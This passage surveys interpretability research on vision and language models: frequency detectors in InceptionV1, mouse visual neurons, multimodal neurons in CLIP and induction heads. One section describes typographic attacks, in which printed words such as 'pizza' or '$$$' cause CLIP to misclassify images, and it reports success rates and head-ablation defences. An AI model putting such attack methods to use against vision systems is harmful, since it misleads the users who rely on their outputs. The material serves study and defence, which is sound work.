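The neuron in 3a might inherit its orientation from the previous layer. That layer would already contain small detectors of texture contrast, each with its own orientation, and the neuron would add up several with the same orientation. The team calls this an equivariant-to-equivariant circuit, where "equivariant" means that when the image rotates, a different neuron in the family responds. Alternatively, the network might create the orientation at this step, in an invariant-to-equivariant circuit. The neurons in the previous layer would then detect fine or smooth texture whatever its direction, and the neuron in 3a would get its orientation from where in its receptive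 field it responds to each.

We can distinguish these accounts from the weights but not from tuning curves, because both circuits could respond to the same images in the same way. If the neuron inherits its orientation, an earlier contrast detector should have a stripe of positive weights along the divide. If the orientation comes from the arrangement, each earlier neuron should have positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other.

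For 3a:110, most of the weights from the previous layer fit the second description. Some earlier neurons excite it from the left and suppress it from the right, and others do the reverse. The team found the same two groups connected to each of the other high-low frequency detectors, arranged in different directions. One group seemed to respond to fine textures and the other to smooth ones.

Neuron 181 in the previous layer is the likeliest candidate for passing an orientation on to 3a:70, because it already appears to detect texture contrast. But its weights to 3a:70 follow the arrangement of the fine-texture group, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall, rather than forming the positive stripe down the middle that inheritance would produce. Schubert and colleagues suggest that neuron 181 simply responds more strongly to high frequencies, in which case it contributes to 3a:70 as a detector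 of fine texture.

### Splitting the weights into two factors

The two groups were still something that people had picked out by looking at weight plots. To check them, Schubert used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as the sum of a few simple ones. Let W(n, p) be the weight from earlier neuron n at position p in a detector's grid. With two factors, the method looks for

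W(n, p) ≈ c₁(n) s₁(p) + c₂(n) s₂(p)

where c₁(n) is how strongly neuron n belongs to the first factor and s₁(p) is that factor's effect at position p. In the ordinary version of the method, none of these numbers may be negative. Schubert and colleagues applied that rule only to c, because the same earlier neuron can excite a detector from one position and suppress it from another.

An invented example has four earlier neurons and two detectors. Detector A responds most strongly to fine texture on the left, and detector B to fine texture at the top.

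| Earlier neuron | A, left | A, right | B, top | B, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +6 | −6 | +3 | −3 |
| Q | +4 | −4 | +2 | −2 |
| R | −4 | +4 | −2 | +2 |
| S | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |

Neurons P and Q have the same pattern at different strengths, and so do R and S. One exact solution gives P and Q values of 3 and 2 in the first factor, with position values of +2, −2, +1 and −1. The weight from P to the left of A is then 3 × 2 = 6. The second factor gives R and S values of 2 and 1, with position values of −2, +2, −1 and +1. The two groups need separate factors because c cannot be negative. If it could, a single factor with P and Q positive and R and S negative would reproduce the whole table, combining fine and smooth texture in one component.

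The researcher chooses how many factors the method returns, so the fact that there were two is not a finding. To see what the factors contained, Schubert and colleagues ran feature visualization on each one, treating it as a weighted combination of neurons. One image showed a generic fine texture and the other a generic smooth one. No single neuron dominated either factor. The five largest values ranged from 0.93 to 0.55 in the high-frequency factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the low-frequency one. The position values were nearly opposite, so where one factor excites a detector, the other suppresses it. The team found a similar pair of factors in the layer before that, although this meant ignoring the non-linear steps in between, which they admit is not a great approximation.

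The factors might still have responded to particular textures that happened to be fine or smooth. To test this, Voss generated images with a single frequency and varied the frequency and orientation. Orientation had little effect on either factor's response. Averaged over all orientations, one factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, as predicted. This is the most convincing step in the argument, because the factorisation used only the weights, and the test on synthetic images could have shown that the team had mislabelled the factors.

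The factorisation may also explain why the fine-textured side was always green and magenta in the original pictures. Some neurons in the high-frequency factor respond slightly to bright greens and magentas, so the team suggests that the colours may be a by-product of the components the network used.

InceptionV1's design may have made the result look tidier. The connections into these neurons pass through a narrow intermediate layer, which already constrains the weights to a form much like the one the factorisation is meant to find. Schubert and colleagues point this out, but say that similar factors appear in networks without such a bottleneck. The evidence that the weights have the proposed arrangement is strong. However, they did not build a copy by hand or edit the weights, so nobody has shown that this arrangement is sufficient, as the hand-built copy did for curves.

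### What later layers do with them

The high-low frequency detectors feed neurons in layer 3b that detect boundaries, bumps, divots, lines, curves and textures. Schubert and colleagues measured how much each neuron draws on the detectors by taking the square root of the sum of its squared weights from them. Eight of the twenty neurons with the highest values take part in some kind of boundary detection.

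The team calls boundary detection "by far" the family's main contribution. However, eight out of twenty is less than half, and the figure would mean more if compared with the proportion of boundary detectors among all the neurons in 3b. The pattern of the weights is better evidence. High-low frequency detectors with a vertical divide excite the vertical boundary detector 3b:345, whether they respond to fine texture on the left or the right. This is how a boundary detector should behave, since an object can be sharper or blurrier than what lies behind it. Edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines also excite 3b:345, so frequency is one cue among several. Negative weights can in effect test whether a surface continues in some direction, by suppressing a neuron when the frequency changes along it.

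Olah and colleagues go further and suggest that boundary detectors are the "goal" of the high-low frequency detectors, because training only creates features that later layers can use. This is plausible, but they infer it from the wiring. Schubert and colleagues report no ablation in which they removed the fifteen neurons to see whether 3b:345 stopped finding blurred backgrounds, or whether the network classified photographs less accurately. The boundary detectors have several other cues available, so they might work quite well without the high-low frequency detectors.

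### The same family in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in three other image classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. These were individual neurons, not combinations chosen to imitate the ones in InceptionV1. They were also at similar depths, measured as the layer's index divided by the total number of layers: 33 per cent in InceptionV1 and InceptionV4, and 29 per cent in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50. AlexNet has so few layers that the next possible values are more than ten percentage points away, so its close match is weaker evidence than those in the deeper networks.

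Other networks also build these detectors in a similar way. Factorising the weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3 again produced one fine-texture factor and one smooth-texture factor. In a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places, the team found candidate detectors for three orientations.

This is stronger evidence for recurrence than the anecdotes in *Zoom In*, and the family is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But all these networks are convolutional and learned from photographs, in which the camera blurs the background. The team also recognised the neurons by their pictures, without a numerical criterion for membership in the family or a count of the networks searched. The team thinks there could be an artificial dataset on which the family does not form.

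### Two-part receptive fields in the mouse

Eyes, like cameras, focus at one distance at a time, so they also produce such images. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, *Nature Neuroscience*, February 2026) described mouse neurons with a similar division. The researchers wanted to know which changes to an image leave a neuron's response strong. Optimising an image takes thousands of small steps, too many to try on a living neuron, so they optimised against a model instead.

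On the first day, the researchers showed awake mice 5,100 natural images in greyscale while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, using a technique that makes active cells fluoresce. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image, then used the networks to synthesise new images. On the second day, they showed the mice these images while recording the same neurons. The median noise-corrected correlation between predicted and measured responses to images not used in training was 0.71, across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice.

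For each neuron, they first synthesised the image predicted to excite it most. They then produced twenty images that differed from one another as much as possible, while each kept at least 85 per cent of the response predicted for the first. This is essentially feature visualization applied to a model of a brain, with the added requirement that the images vary. They also tested the method on simulated cells whose behaviour they already knew, including "complex cells", which respond to stripes of one orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall. The synthesised images varied as expected.

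In many of the mouse neurons, the twenty images agreed in one part of the receptive field, the area of the image that affects the neuron. In the other part they looked like different pieces cut from a single texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. They turned it into a rule for making new images:

image = F × M + V × T

where M is the most exciting image, T is a random piece of the neuron's preferred texture, and the masks F and V select the fixed and the variable part. A rival rule filled the whole field with texture. They then showed living neurons images made in all these ways.

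| Images shown to the living neurons | Average response |
|---|---|
| Twenty varied images | 75% of the response to the most exciting image (predicted: 85%) |
| Random alterations of the most exciting image | 55% of the response to the varied images |
| Similar natural patches | 63% of the response to the varied images |
| Images made by the two-part rule | 86% of the response to the varied images |
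| Images made by the all-texture rule | 31% of the response to the varied images |

The first result comes from 500 neurons in eight mice. The shortfall from 85 to 75 per cent is larger than chance would explain, so the model somewhat overestimated how well the images would work, but they still worked far better than the controls. The altered images and natural patches were closer to the most exciting image, pixel by pixel, than the varied images were, but excited the neurons less, so similarity alone doesn't explain the result. Most of the tests used neurons with unusually varied images, though Ding and colleagues report that a random selection of neurons behaved similarly.

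Both parts of the most exciting image contribute to the response, but the variable, textured part contributes much more. Covering the fixed part reduced the response to 74 per cent, and covering the variable part reduced it to 33 per cent.

Photographs alone would probably not have revealed this structure. Ding and colleagues ran 41 million patches of natural images through the model, and only 0.006 per cent produced a response as strong as the synthesised images did. For nearly two-thirds of the neurons, they found no more than twenty such patches. They used the synthesised images both to form the hypothesis and to test it.

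The connection with frequency is less secure. In about three-quarters of the neurons, the variable part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part. To test whether the neurons favour boundaries between frequencies, Ding and colleagues took photographs of birds, kept the outlines, and replaced the bird and the background with striped patterns. For 99.1 per cent of 1,200 neurons, the most exciting image contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in frequency for 39.2 per cent of the neurons, only in orientation for 21.6 per cent, and in both for 38.3 per cent. By contrast, most of the simulated cells preferred a single uniform pattern. Ding and colleagues ran this test only in the model, not in mice, so the preference for frequency boundaries is still a prediction.

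The published paper briefly compares the two-part structure to the high-low frequency detectors of Schubert and colleagues, describing the two as closely parallel. It suggests that invariance of this kind, with its bias in frequency, "may be a common feature shared between biological and artificial visual systems" for detecting boundaries. The abstract of the April 2025 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, went further. It stated that similar patterns strongly activate certain units in artificial networks, suggesting that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The published abstract omits that sentence. Both versions cite Schubert and colleagues for the artificial units, and neither reports an experiment on those units.

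The parallel with mouse neurons may also be weaker than it looks. In InceptionV1, the low-frequency factor responds to smooth texture in almost any orientation, so the smooth side of a detector should accept many different patterns. The fixed side of a mouse neuron is more selective. When Ding and colleagues replaced its contents with random patches of natural images, the response fell to 55 per cent. Synthesising twenty varied images for each of the fifteen detectors in InceptionV1 would show whether their smooth side is equally selective.

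## Multimodal neurons in CLIP

Curve and frequency detectors respond to shapes and textures, so researchers could test them by drawing arcs and stripes. Neurons near the output of a network may respond to something broader, such as a person or a country, which no single drawing can represent. In March 2021, several researchers who had studied curve detectors described such neurons in CLIP, a model OpenAI had announced two months earlier.

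### Matching images to captions

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector. If u is the vector for an image and v the vector for a caption, their similarity is

sim = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. The training data are images from the internet with their captions. Training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption, and lowers the similarity between the image and other captions. To classify photographs with the finished model, a user writes a short caption for each category, such as "a photo of a tabby cat", and picks the caption most similar to the photograph.

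This training rewards more than recognizing objects. Knowing who a speaker is and what they talk about helps in captioning a photograph of them at a podium. Writing in an image is also a good clue to its caption.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) concentrated on the convolutional image encoder of RN50x4, a mid-sized version of CLIP. They call a neuron multimodal if it responds to the same theme in photographs, drawings and images of written words. The image encoder processes these words as pixels, without using the text encoder. The team was less interested in the match between images and captions, since CLIP is trained to produce it.

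### The Spider-Man neuron

The contribution notes credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that it was learning to read. Michael Petrov had built the tools for large-scale collection of dataset examples, and he and Gabriel Goh found the first multimodal neuron by looking through those examples. This neuron, number 244 in the last convolutional layer, responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". For comparison, the team showed a person-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

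Dataset examples were well suited to this discovery because the variety in the grid was the finding. A single optimised image is less useful for such a neuron. The optimiser tends either to merge the different subjects into nonsense or to show only one of them. Goh therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text. The researcher first trains a small classifier to recognise the theme from the activations of an early layer. The optimiser then maximises

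f(g(x)) + wᵀ[ g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) ]

where g(x) is the early layer's activations for image x, f is the calculation from there to the neuron, and w is the classifier's weights. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and ∇f measures how much each early activation would raise the neuron's output. The second term therefore rewards elements of the theme only in so far as they also excite the neuron.

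These images need careful reading because the researcher chose part of their content. For example, the "face" image for a happiness neuron contains a face because Goh asked for one, so only the smile is evidence about the neuron.

The team also rendered English words as images and ranked them by how strongly they activated each neuron. This test is the closest equivalent to the drawn curves in the earlier work. Some neurons responded to spelling rather than meaning. One detector for the ending "-ing" responds roughly according to how many letters would have to change to produce it.

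Feature visualizations sometimes contained information that the researchers did not have, which wishful interpretation can't explain. One of the first visualizations for a South Africa neuron included the word "Imbewu", which the team then learned was the title of a South African television drama.

To estimate how common interpretable neurons are, the team examined a sample of 50 from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76 per cent interpretable, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 88 per cent. A further 18 per cent were polysemantic but had recognisable parts, and 6 per cent remained unexplained. A sample is much better evidence than hand-picked examples, and the study of curve detectors had no such sample. However, the interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that other people would have judged the same 50 neurons differently. "Interpretable"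 is also a wider category than "multimodal", so the sample does not show how many neurons respond to photographs, drawings and words alike.

### Testing the Donald Trump neuron

Different versions of CLIP have neurons for different people, but the team found one for Donald Trump in every version it examined. It responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him and to "Make America Great Again" hats. The team tested it with a conditional activation plot, labelling sampled images blind as Cammarata had done for curves. They had to run millions of images through the network to fill the most extreme bands of activation.

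The plot for this neuron used about 650 images. Of those that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90 per cent were related to Trump. A value that high would essentially never occur in a bell curve, but these neurons' activations have much thicker tails. At lower activations the neuron also responds to his associates, including Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

As with the curve detectors, the plot does not show what share of relevant images activate the neuron. To address this, Goh and colleagues searched the web for pictures of eleven well-known people "giving a speech at a microphone", kept the clear photographs of faces, and compared the neuron's median response to each person. The shared setting strengthens the test, because a neuron that merely detected politicians at microphones would respond similarly to Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. Instead, the responses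 roughly followed how closely each person is associated with Trump. The team acknowledges that a search engine's top results are not a random sample of photographs.

The labelling also showed, unexpectedly, that images related to black and gay rights consistently gave strongly negative activations. There were only four such images, so the team searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each without looking at their activations. This was a good way to follow up an unexpected pattern because it tested the hypothesis on different images from those that had suggested it. The new images had activations roughly three to six standard deviations below zero. Specific symbols, such as rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr., had a stronger effect than general ones.

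The meaning of the negative values is less clear. The neuron also responds negatively to the video game *Fortnite* and to musicians such as Eminem, so "the opposite of Trump" is a loose description at best. The negative values give some information about how the neuron weighs its inputs, but the ReLU sets them all to zero, so later layers cannot use them to distinguish a rainbow flag from any other image that does not activate the neuron.

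A plot of more than 400 labelled images changed the interpretation of another neuron, one associated with Africa. The neuron responds most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols, but at medium activations, which are far more common, it responds mostly to people of African descent. Someone looking only at a grid of the strongest examples would probably have taken it for a detector of national symbols and missed most of what activates it in practice.

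### From neurons to emotion words

These tests concern what the neurons respond to. To find out what the neurons contribute to CLIP's output, the team looked at how the image encoder's last layer connects to the text encoder. They approximated the match between an image and a text as

match = (xᵀ W y) / (|x| |y|)

where x is the vector of neurons in the image encoder's last convolutional layer, y is the text vector, and W is a matrix of weights. For a given sentence, Wy lists how much each neuron adds to the match. The approximation ignores differences between positions in the image, and Goh and colleagues call it "somewhat extreme".

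The largest contributions came from a "success" neuron and a "grumpy" neuron for "I feel jealous", and from "relaxed" and "grumpy" neurons for "I feel bored". English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, and such combinations could explain how the model represents them.

The team checked these results by intervening on individual neurons. For each emotion they illustrated, they raised the activation of the neuron with the largest contribution while the network processed a blank image, and confirmed that the match with the emotion word increased. This is causal evidence, which the work on high-low frequency detectors lacked, but it is limited to one neuron at a time on a blank image. It shows that activating the "success" neuron can increase the match with "jealous", but not that CLIP combines success and grumpiness when it processes a photograph of a jealous person.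 The team also removed some neurons from the lists by hand, which makes the combinations look tidier than the raw results.

In another experiment, the team classified ImageNet photographs with a linear model that used an average of only three neurons per category. The correct category was among the model's top five predictions 56.4 per cent of the time. That is poor by modern standards but impressive for so few neurons, and it shows how much information each one carries. The result does not show that CLIP uses the same neurons when it matches photographs with captions.

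### Typographic attacks

If a neuron responds to both an object and its name, then writing the name on a different object might make CLIP misidentify it. Radford proposed testing this once the team knew that CLIP was using text to classify images. They labelled household objects with the wrong names, which often changed CLIP's classification. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack.

Chelsea Voss investigated the attacks more systematically. The automated version printed a word in the same style at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's activations then classified each image. Without added text, it was right 74.2 per cent of the time. An attack counted as a success only if it switched the classifier's answer from another category to the target category. In one example, printing "pizza" on a photograph of a chihuahua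 raised the probability of "pizza" to 83.7 per cent and lowered that of "Chihuahua" from 17.5 to 1.5 per cent.

| Target category | Added text | How the team found the text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | Looking at neurons | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | Brute-force search | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | Looking at neurons | 8.44% | 46.5% |
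| Piggy bank | $$$ | Looking at neurons | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The team reports success rates of up to 97 per cent for the best attacks. Text covering part of the object can't explain these results, because each attack had to produce a particular wrong answer. Covering the chihuahua's face might make it harder to recognise, but would not make CLIP classify it as a pizza.

The team found some of the attack words by looking at the neurons. For example, a neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and "$", and one that responds to waste containers also responds to "trash" and "garbage". A brute-force search that tested short ImageNet category names as attacks produced "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library".

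Inspecting neurons was not necessary to find the weakness. Radford's observation that CLIP could read was enough to suggest it, and an automatic search was enough to find words that worked. Inspection contributed the indirect words, such as "meow" and "$$$", which a safety check that tested only category names would have missed. But a search through a whole dictionary would have included "trash" and "meow" too, so the advantage of inspection was partly that it saved effort. Goh and colleagues also list the words that worked without saying how many words chosen by inspecting neurons failed, so it is impossible to say how reliable the method was.

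The attacks are strong evidence that written words influence CLIP's answers, but weaker evidence that particular neurons are responsible. A companion post, OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, attributes the piggy-bank attack to "$$$" forcing a finance neuron to fire. That is plausible, but testing it would require suppressing this neuron's activation while showing CLIP the altered photograph, and neither account reports such a test.

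### Missing neurons and uncertain labels

CLIP can often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood. OpenAI's researchers tried hard to find a San Francisco neuron but did not find one, and the city did not seem to break down into simpler concepts such as "California" and "city". They suggest that the information is encoded as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated structure. Most of the people CLIP recognises do not have their own neuron either. Even a well-labelled list of CLIP's neurons would therefore leave out some of what it can recognise.

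The labels also depend on the observer's judgment. The team estimates that about 4 per cent of RN50x4's neurons represent regions of the world, but says that a looser definition would give as much as 8 per cent. Counting only neurons whose five most activating words were all geographical gave 2.5 per cent, or 64 neurons. This strict rule excludes a Canada neuron that responds to "hockey".

RN50x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa. The researchers admit that they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate the differences, and their labels suggest this too. In the text, they choose the "East Africa neuron" for closer study, but the caption to the plot describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", and Ghana is in West Africa. Hiding the activations from the labeller doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. However, OpenAI published feature visualizations and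 dataset examples for every neuron in RN50x4, so people with other knowledge can check the labels.

Some neurons respond to words that have little in common except their spelling. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined" and suggest that they may first respond to a superficial overlap between two concepts and later to other kinds of image, though they have not ruled out coincidence. This complicates the idea of a multimodal neuron, because a neuron may respond to both a word and a photograph without the two sharing a meaning.

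Inspection revealed associations that nobody had thought to test. One neuron responds to images of the words "terrorism" and "attack" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". To check whether the bias extended beyond this neuron, the team compared the whole layer's activations for different written words. They first subtracted the average over 10,000 words, because all images of black text on white produce similar activations. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was 0.52, higher than for any other word that did not contain "terror", which showed that the bias was not limited to one neuron. Without the subtraction, the similarity between "Terrorism" and "Muslim" was about 0.98, which would have greatly exaggerated the association.

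### The comparison with "Halle Berry" neurons

The article opens with a comparison to the human brain. In 2005 Rodrigo Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients. One neuron responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, including some of her in costume as Catwoman, to drawings of her, and to her written name. It did not respond to other famous actors. Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that seemed strikingly similar. They did not find a Jennifer Aniston neuron, another of Quiroga's examples, but they found one for the television series *Friends* that responds to her.

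The CLIP neurons and the human neurons respond in similar ways, but this is not evidence that they share a mechanism. In notes written with Bau, Sheridan Feucht finds the comparison a little odd. CLIP has to relate images to the meaning of captions to do well in training, so abstract responses are expected, although it is surprising that some are concentrated in single neurons. The human result is also contentious, and Gabriel Kreiman, who co-authored the 2005 study, has since come to doubt this line of work.

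Goh and colleagues avoid the term "concept neurons", which neuroscientists have used for similar cells, because it might encourage people to read too much into the artificial neurons. They prefer to think of them as visual versions of the topic features found in language models, which respond to a cluster of related things. The Trump neuron also responds, more weakly, to Mike Pence, which fits this view better than the idea of a neuron reserved for one person.

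### Sparse features in newer versions of CLIP

Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve problems like San Francisco's missing neuron. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained them on a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer. They then set one feature at a time to a high value and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. A feature scores 1 if it puts all the probability on one word, and about 1/n if it spreads the probability evenly over n words.

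In a sample from one late layer, changing individual neurons gave access to about 50 of the 5,000 words, and changing autoencoder features to about 550. This supports the view that many concepts lie in directions that no single neuron represents. However, the autoencoder had 49,152 features and the layer only 768 neurons, and about the same proportion of each, 10 to 15 per cent, could be steered. The wider coverage therefore comes from having more features, not from a higher success rate. The score also doesn't measure whether the words are related, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promotes two kinds of carrot.

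*Sparse CLIP* (2026) instead enforces sparsity during CLIP's own training. It reports interpretable features that apply to both images and text, unlike those of most autoencoders trained on the image encoder alone. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes describing CLIP's sparse features by their "information scope" as well as their meaning, and measures that scope with a score for how much a feature depends on context.

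Researchers still lack a reliable way to tell which sparse features are interpretable. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared several measures of interpretability on three other image encoders. In one measure, a language model describes a feature from captions of image patches and then predicts the feature's activation on other patches. The established measures did not correlate with this one or with each other. The study did not test CLIP, but its result is a reason for caution about any claim that rests on a single score.

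### The attention heads that carry written words

Typographic attacks remain a problem. They reduced accuracy by an average of 26 per cent across 99 vision-language models on the SCAM benchmark, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots. Recent work has gone further than Goh and colleagues in identifying the components responsible for this vulnerability, though in transformer versions of CLIP rather than in RN50x4.

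Besides the image patches, these encoders process one extra position, the class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) printed wrong labels on photographs and trained two probes on the class token at each layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the printed word. Information about the object built up gradually across the layers, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half. At the final layer, the word probe was more than 99 per cent accurate.

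The researchers then looked for attention heads that move this information to the class token. They added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured the share of each head's attention that fell on the text patches. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above average, all in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy began to rise quickly only after these heads.

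Because attention alone does not show what a head contributes, the researchers also intervened. They went through the heads from the highest score down and ablated each one whose removal made CLIP more resistant to printed words, stopping before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a full percentage point. This removed at most 10.1 per cent of the heads and raised accuracy on photographs with printed labels by up to 22 percentage points on one synthetic test set. In a second experiment, they made the class token in the selected heads attend more to itself and less to the image patches. This weakened the printed-word attacks, and the reverse change strengthened them.

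Visual inspection still played a part in this work. The highest-scoring head attended more to patches when an image contained added text, but it also did so for some of the ordinary photographs. These looked like false positives until the researchers examined them and found watermarks and copyright tags. A linear classifier trained to separate the two sets of images did so perfectly, but its score was misleading because it had learned to recognise the artificial text and missed many photographs with real writing in them.

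In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained sparse features separately for each attention head and used two scores to find the heads that process text. The first score measures how much a feature's activation depends on patches that contain added text. The second measures how similar the feature's activating images are to one another. This similarity should be low for text features, because photographs that share only some writing should have little else in common. In the last fifth of the layers, heads that scored high on the first measure tended to score low on the second. Liu and colleagues then stopped the class token from attending to image patches in the selected heads.

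The table gives average accuracy for five sizes of CLIP. The last three columns show results on sets of images with misleading text. Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that trains an extra token to go before each category name.

| Method | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
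| Hufe and colleagues, as they reported it | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, text score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, similarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |

Both methods based on attention heads recover much of the lost accuracy with little harm otherwise, which is good evidence that written words affect CLIP's answer through the selected heads. Joseph and colleagues got a similar result by suppressing about 1 per cent of their sparse features. In their smaller model, accuracy on the Disentangling images rose from 54 to 79 per cent, though Defense-Prefix reached 83 per cent.

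The similarity score has a weakness because Liu and colleagues use CLIP itself to measure whether two images are alike. They assume that CLIP compares images by their visual content, but its Spider-Man neuron responds to the word "spider" as well as to the animal. Such a feature would activate on a mixture of photographs and writing and might get an intermediate score. The method leaves heads with intermediate scores unassigned, so it is better at finding where text enters the class token than where CLIP combines words and pictures. For the same reason, these experiments don't show whether "$$$" works through the finance neuron.

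## Induction heads in attention plots

Attention plots of language models, like the attention measurements in CLIP, do not show what a head contributes. Induction heads produce the best-known pattern in these plots.

Language models predict the next token. In an example from a passage about someone named Smith, Quanta Magazine (2022) replaces the name with an invented one, "Gigamuru". A person still expects the name to recur, but a model cannot have memorised anything about a word it has never seen. A model with two layers of attention heads can still predict the name with a simple rule: if B followed A earlier in the text, predict B when A appears again. Elhage and colleagues coined the term "induction heads" for the heads that carry out this rule.

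### The diagonal stripe

Suppose a model reads the sequence A B C D A B C D. The table shows the attention pattern of a perfect induction head during the second half. Each row is the token the model is reading, each column is a token it might attend to, and dashes mark later tokens, which the model cannot attend to.

| | A₁ | B₁ | C₁ | D₁ | A₂ | B₂ | C₂ | D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
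| A₂ | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| B₂ | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| C₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| D₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second A attends to the first B, the second B to the first C, and so on, which gives a diagonal stripe three positions back. Each token's earlier copy is four positions back, but the head attends to the token after that copy, because that is the one to predict.

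During the first half of the sequence, an induction head has no earlier copies to match, so it attends to the very start of the text and does almost nothing. In a raw plot, this idle attention can be as conspicuous as the stripe. Attention maps of vision models also have misleading bright spots. Elhage and colleagues reduce the problem by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head draws from that position. These vectors are short where the attention is idle, so the idle attention looks fainter in the plot.

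The prefix-matching score turns the stripe into a number. If the repeated block has n tokens, the score is

(1/n) Σᵢ Aᵢ,ᵢ₋ₙ₊₁

where i runs over the positions in the second copy of the block. A perfect head scores 1.0. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all the positions it can see puts 1/5 on the stripe at the fifth token, then 1/6, 1/7 and 1/8, for an average of about 0.16. With a block of 25 tokens, the same even spread scores less than 0.03, so a high score means more on a longer sequence.

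The stripe in the small example could also come from a head that always attends three positions back, whatever the tokens are. Such a head would also score 1.0. A researcher can tell the two apart by changing the block length, n. The induction head's stripe moves to n − 1 positions back, while the other head's stripe stays three positions back.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured prefix matching on 25 random tokens repeated four times, and averaged over ten such sequences. In ordinary prose, a head might attend to a plausible next word because it has learned which words tend to follow which. Those patterns are absent from random sequences, so the test is hard to pass without matching prefixes.

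### Plots, weights or loss curves

The stripe is easy to recognise, and Chris Olah may have discovered induction heads by seeing it. The contribution notes of the 2021 paper credit him with the discovery but don't mention what he was looking at.

The order of the paper's demonstration suggests that the analysis of weights came before the attention plots. Elhage and colleagues first report how strongly each second-layer head in a small model reads what each first-layer head writes. A few second-layer heads stand out because they draw on one particular first-layer head. The paper then turns to attention plots over the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, where those heads often attend to an earlier copy of the token that comes next. This order is weak evidence about the history, because papers are often arranged for the reader's convenience.

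Loss curves are a third candidate. According to the notes to the 2022 paper, Olah was the first to find the "induction bump", a brief change in how fast a two-layer model improves during training. It is unclear from the notes whether he found it before or after induction heads.

The team used attention plots daily. Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson had built an internal website where colleagues could edit a text and watch the attention patterns change, and the 2021 paper calls it very important to developing the team's thinking. The plots helped the team understand the heads, but neither paper's notes establish that the team discovered them in a plot.

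### Why the rule takes two heads

To choose where to attend, a head gives every pair of positions a score. If xᵢ is the vector at the current position and xⱼ the vector at an earlier one, then

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ Q xⱼ and Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

where Q is a matrix fixed by training, and k runs over all the positions visible from i. The second step turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.

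In the first layer, each vector contains information only about its own token and perhaps its position. A first-layer head at the second A can compare "A" with "B", but it cannot distinguish a B that came after an A from any other B. A one-layer model of the usual design therefore cannot form an induction head.

Two layers can do it as follows:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back from every token and copies what it finds. The vector at the first B now also carries the information that A came before it.
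2. An induction head in the second layer compares the current token, the second A, with this added information at every earlier position. It finds a match at the first B and attends there.
3. The induction head copies B, which raises the model's probability that B comes next.

The second step makes the attention score depend on the token before the one attended to:

sᵢⱼ ≈ tᵢᵀ W tⱼ₋₁

where tᵢ stands for the token at position i, and W combines the weights of both heads. If W gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens, the result is the diagonal stripe. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the earlier head alters the "key", the side of the comparison that belongs to the attended position.

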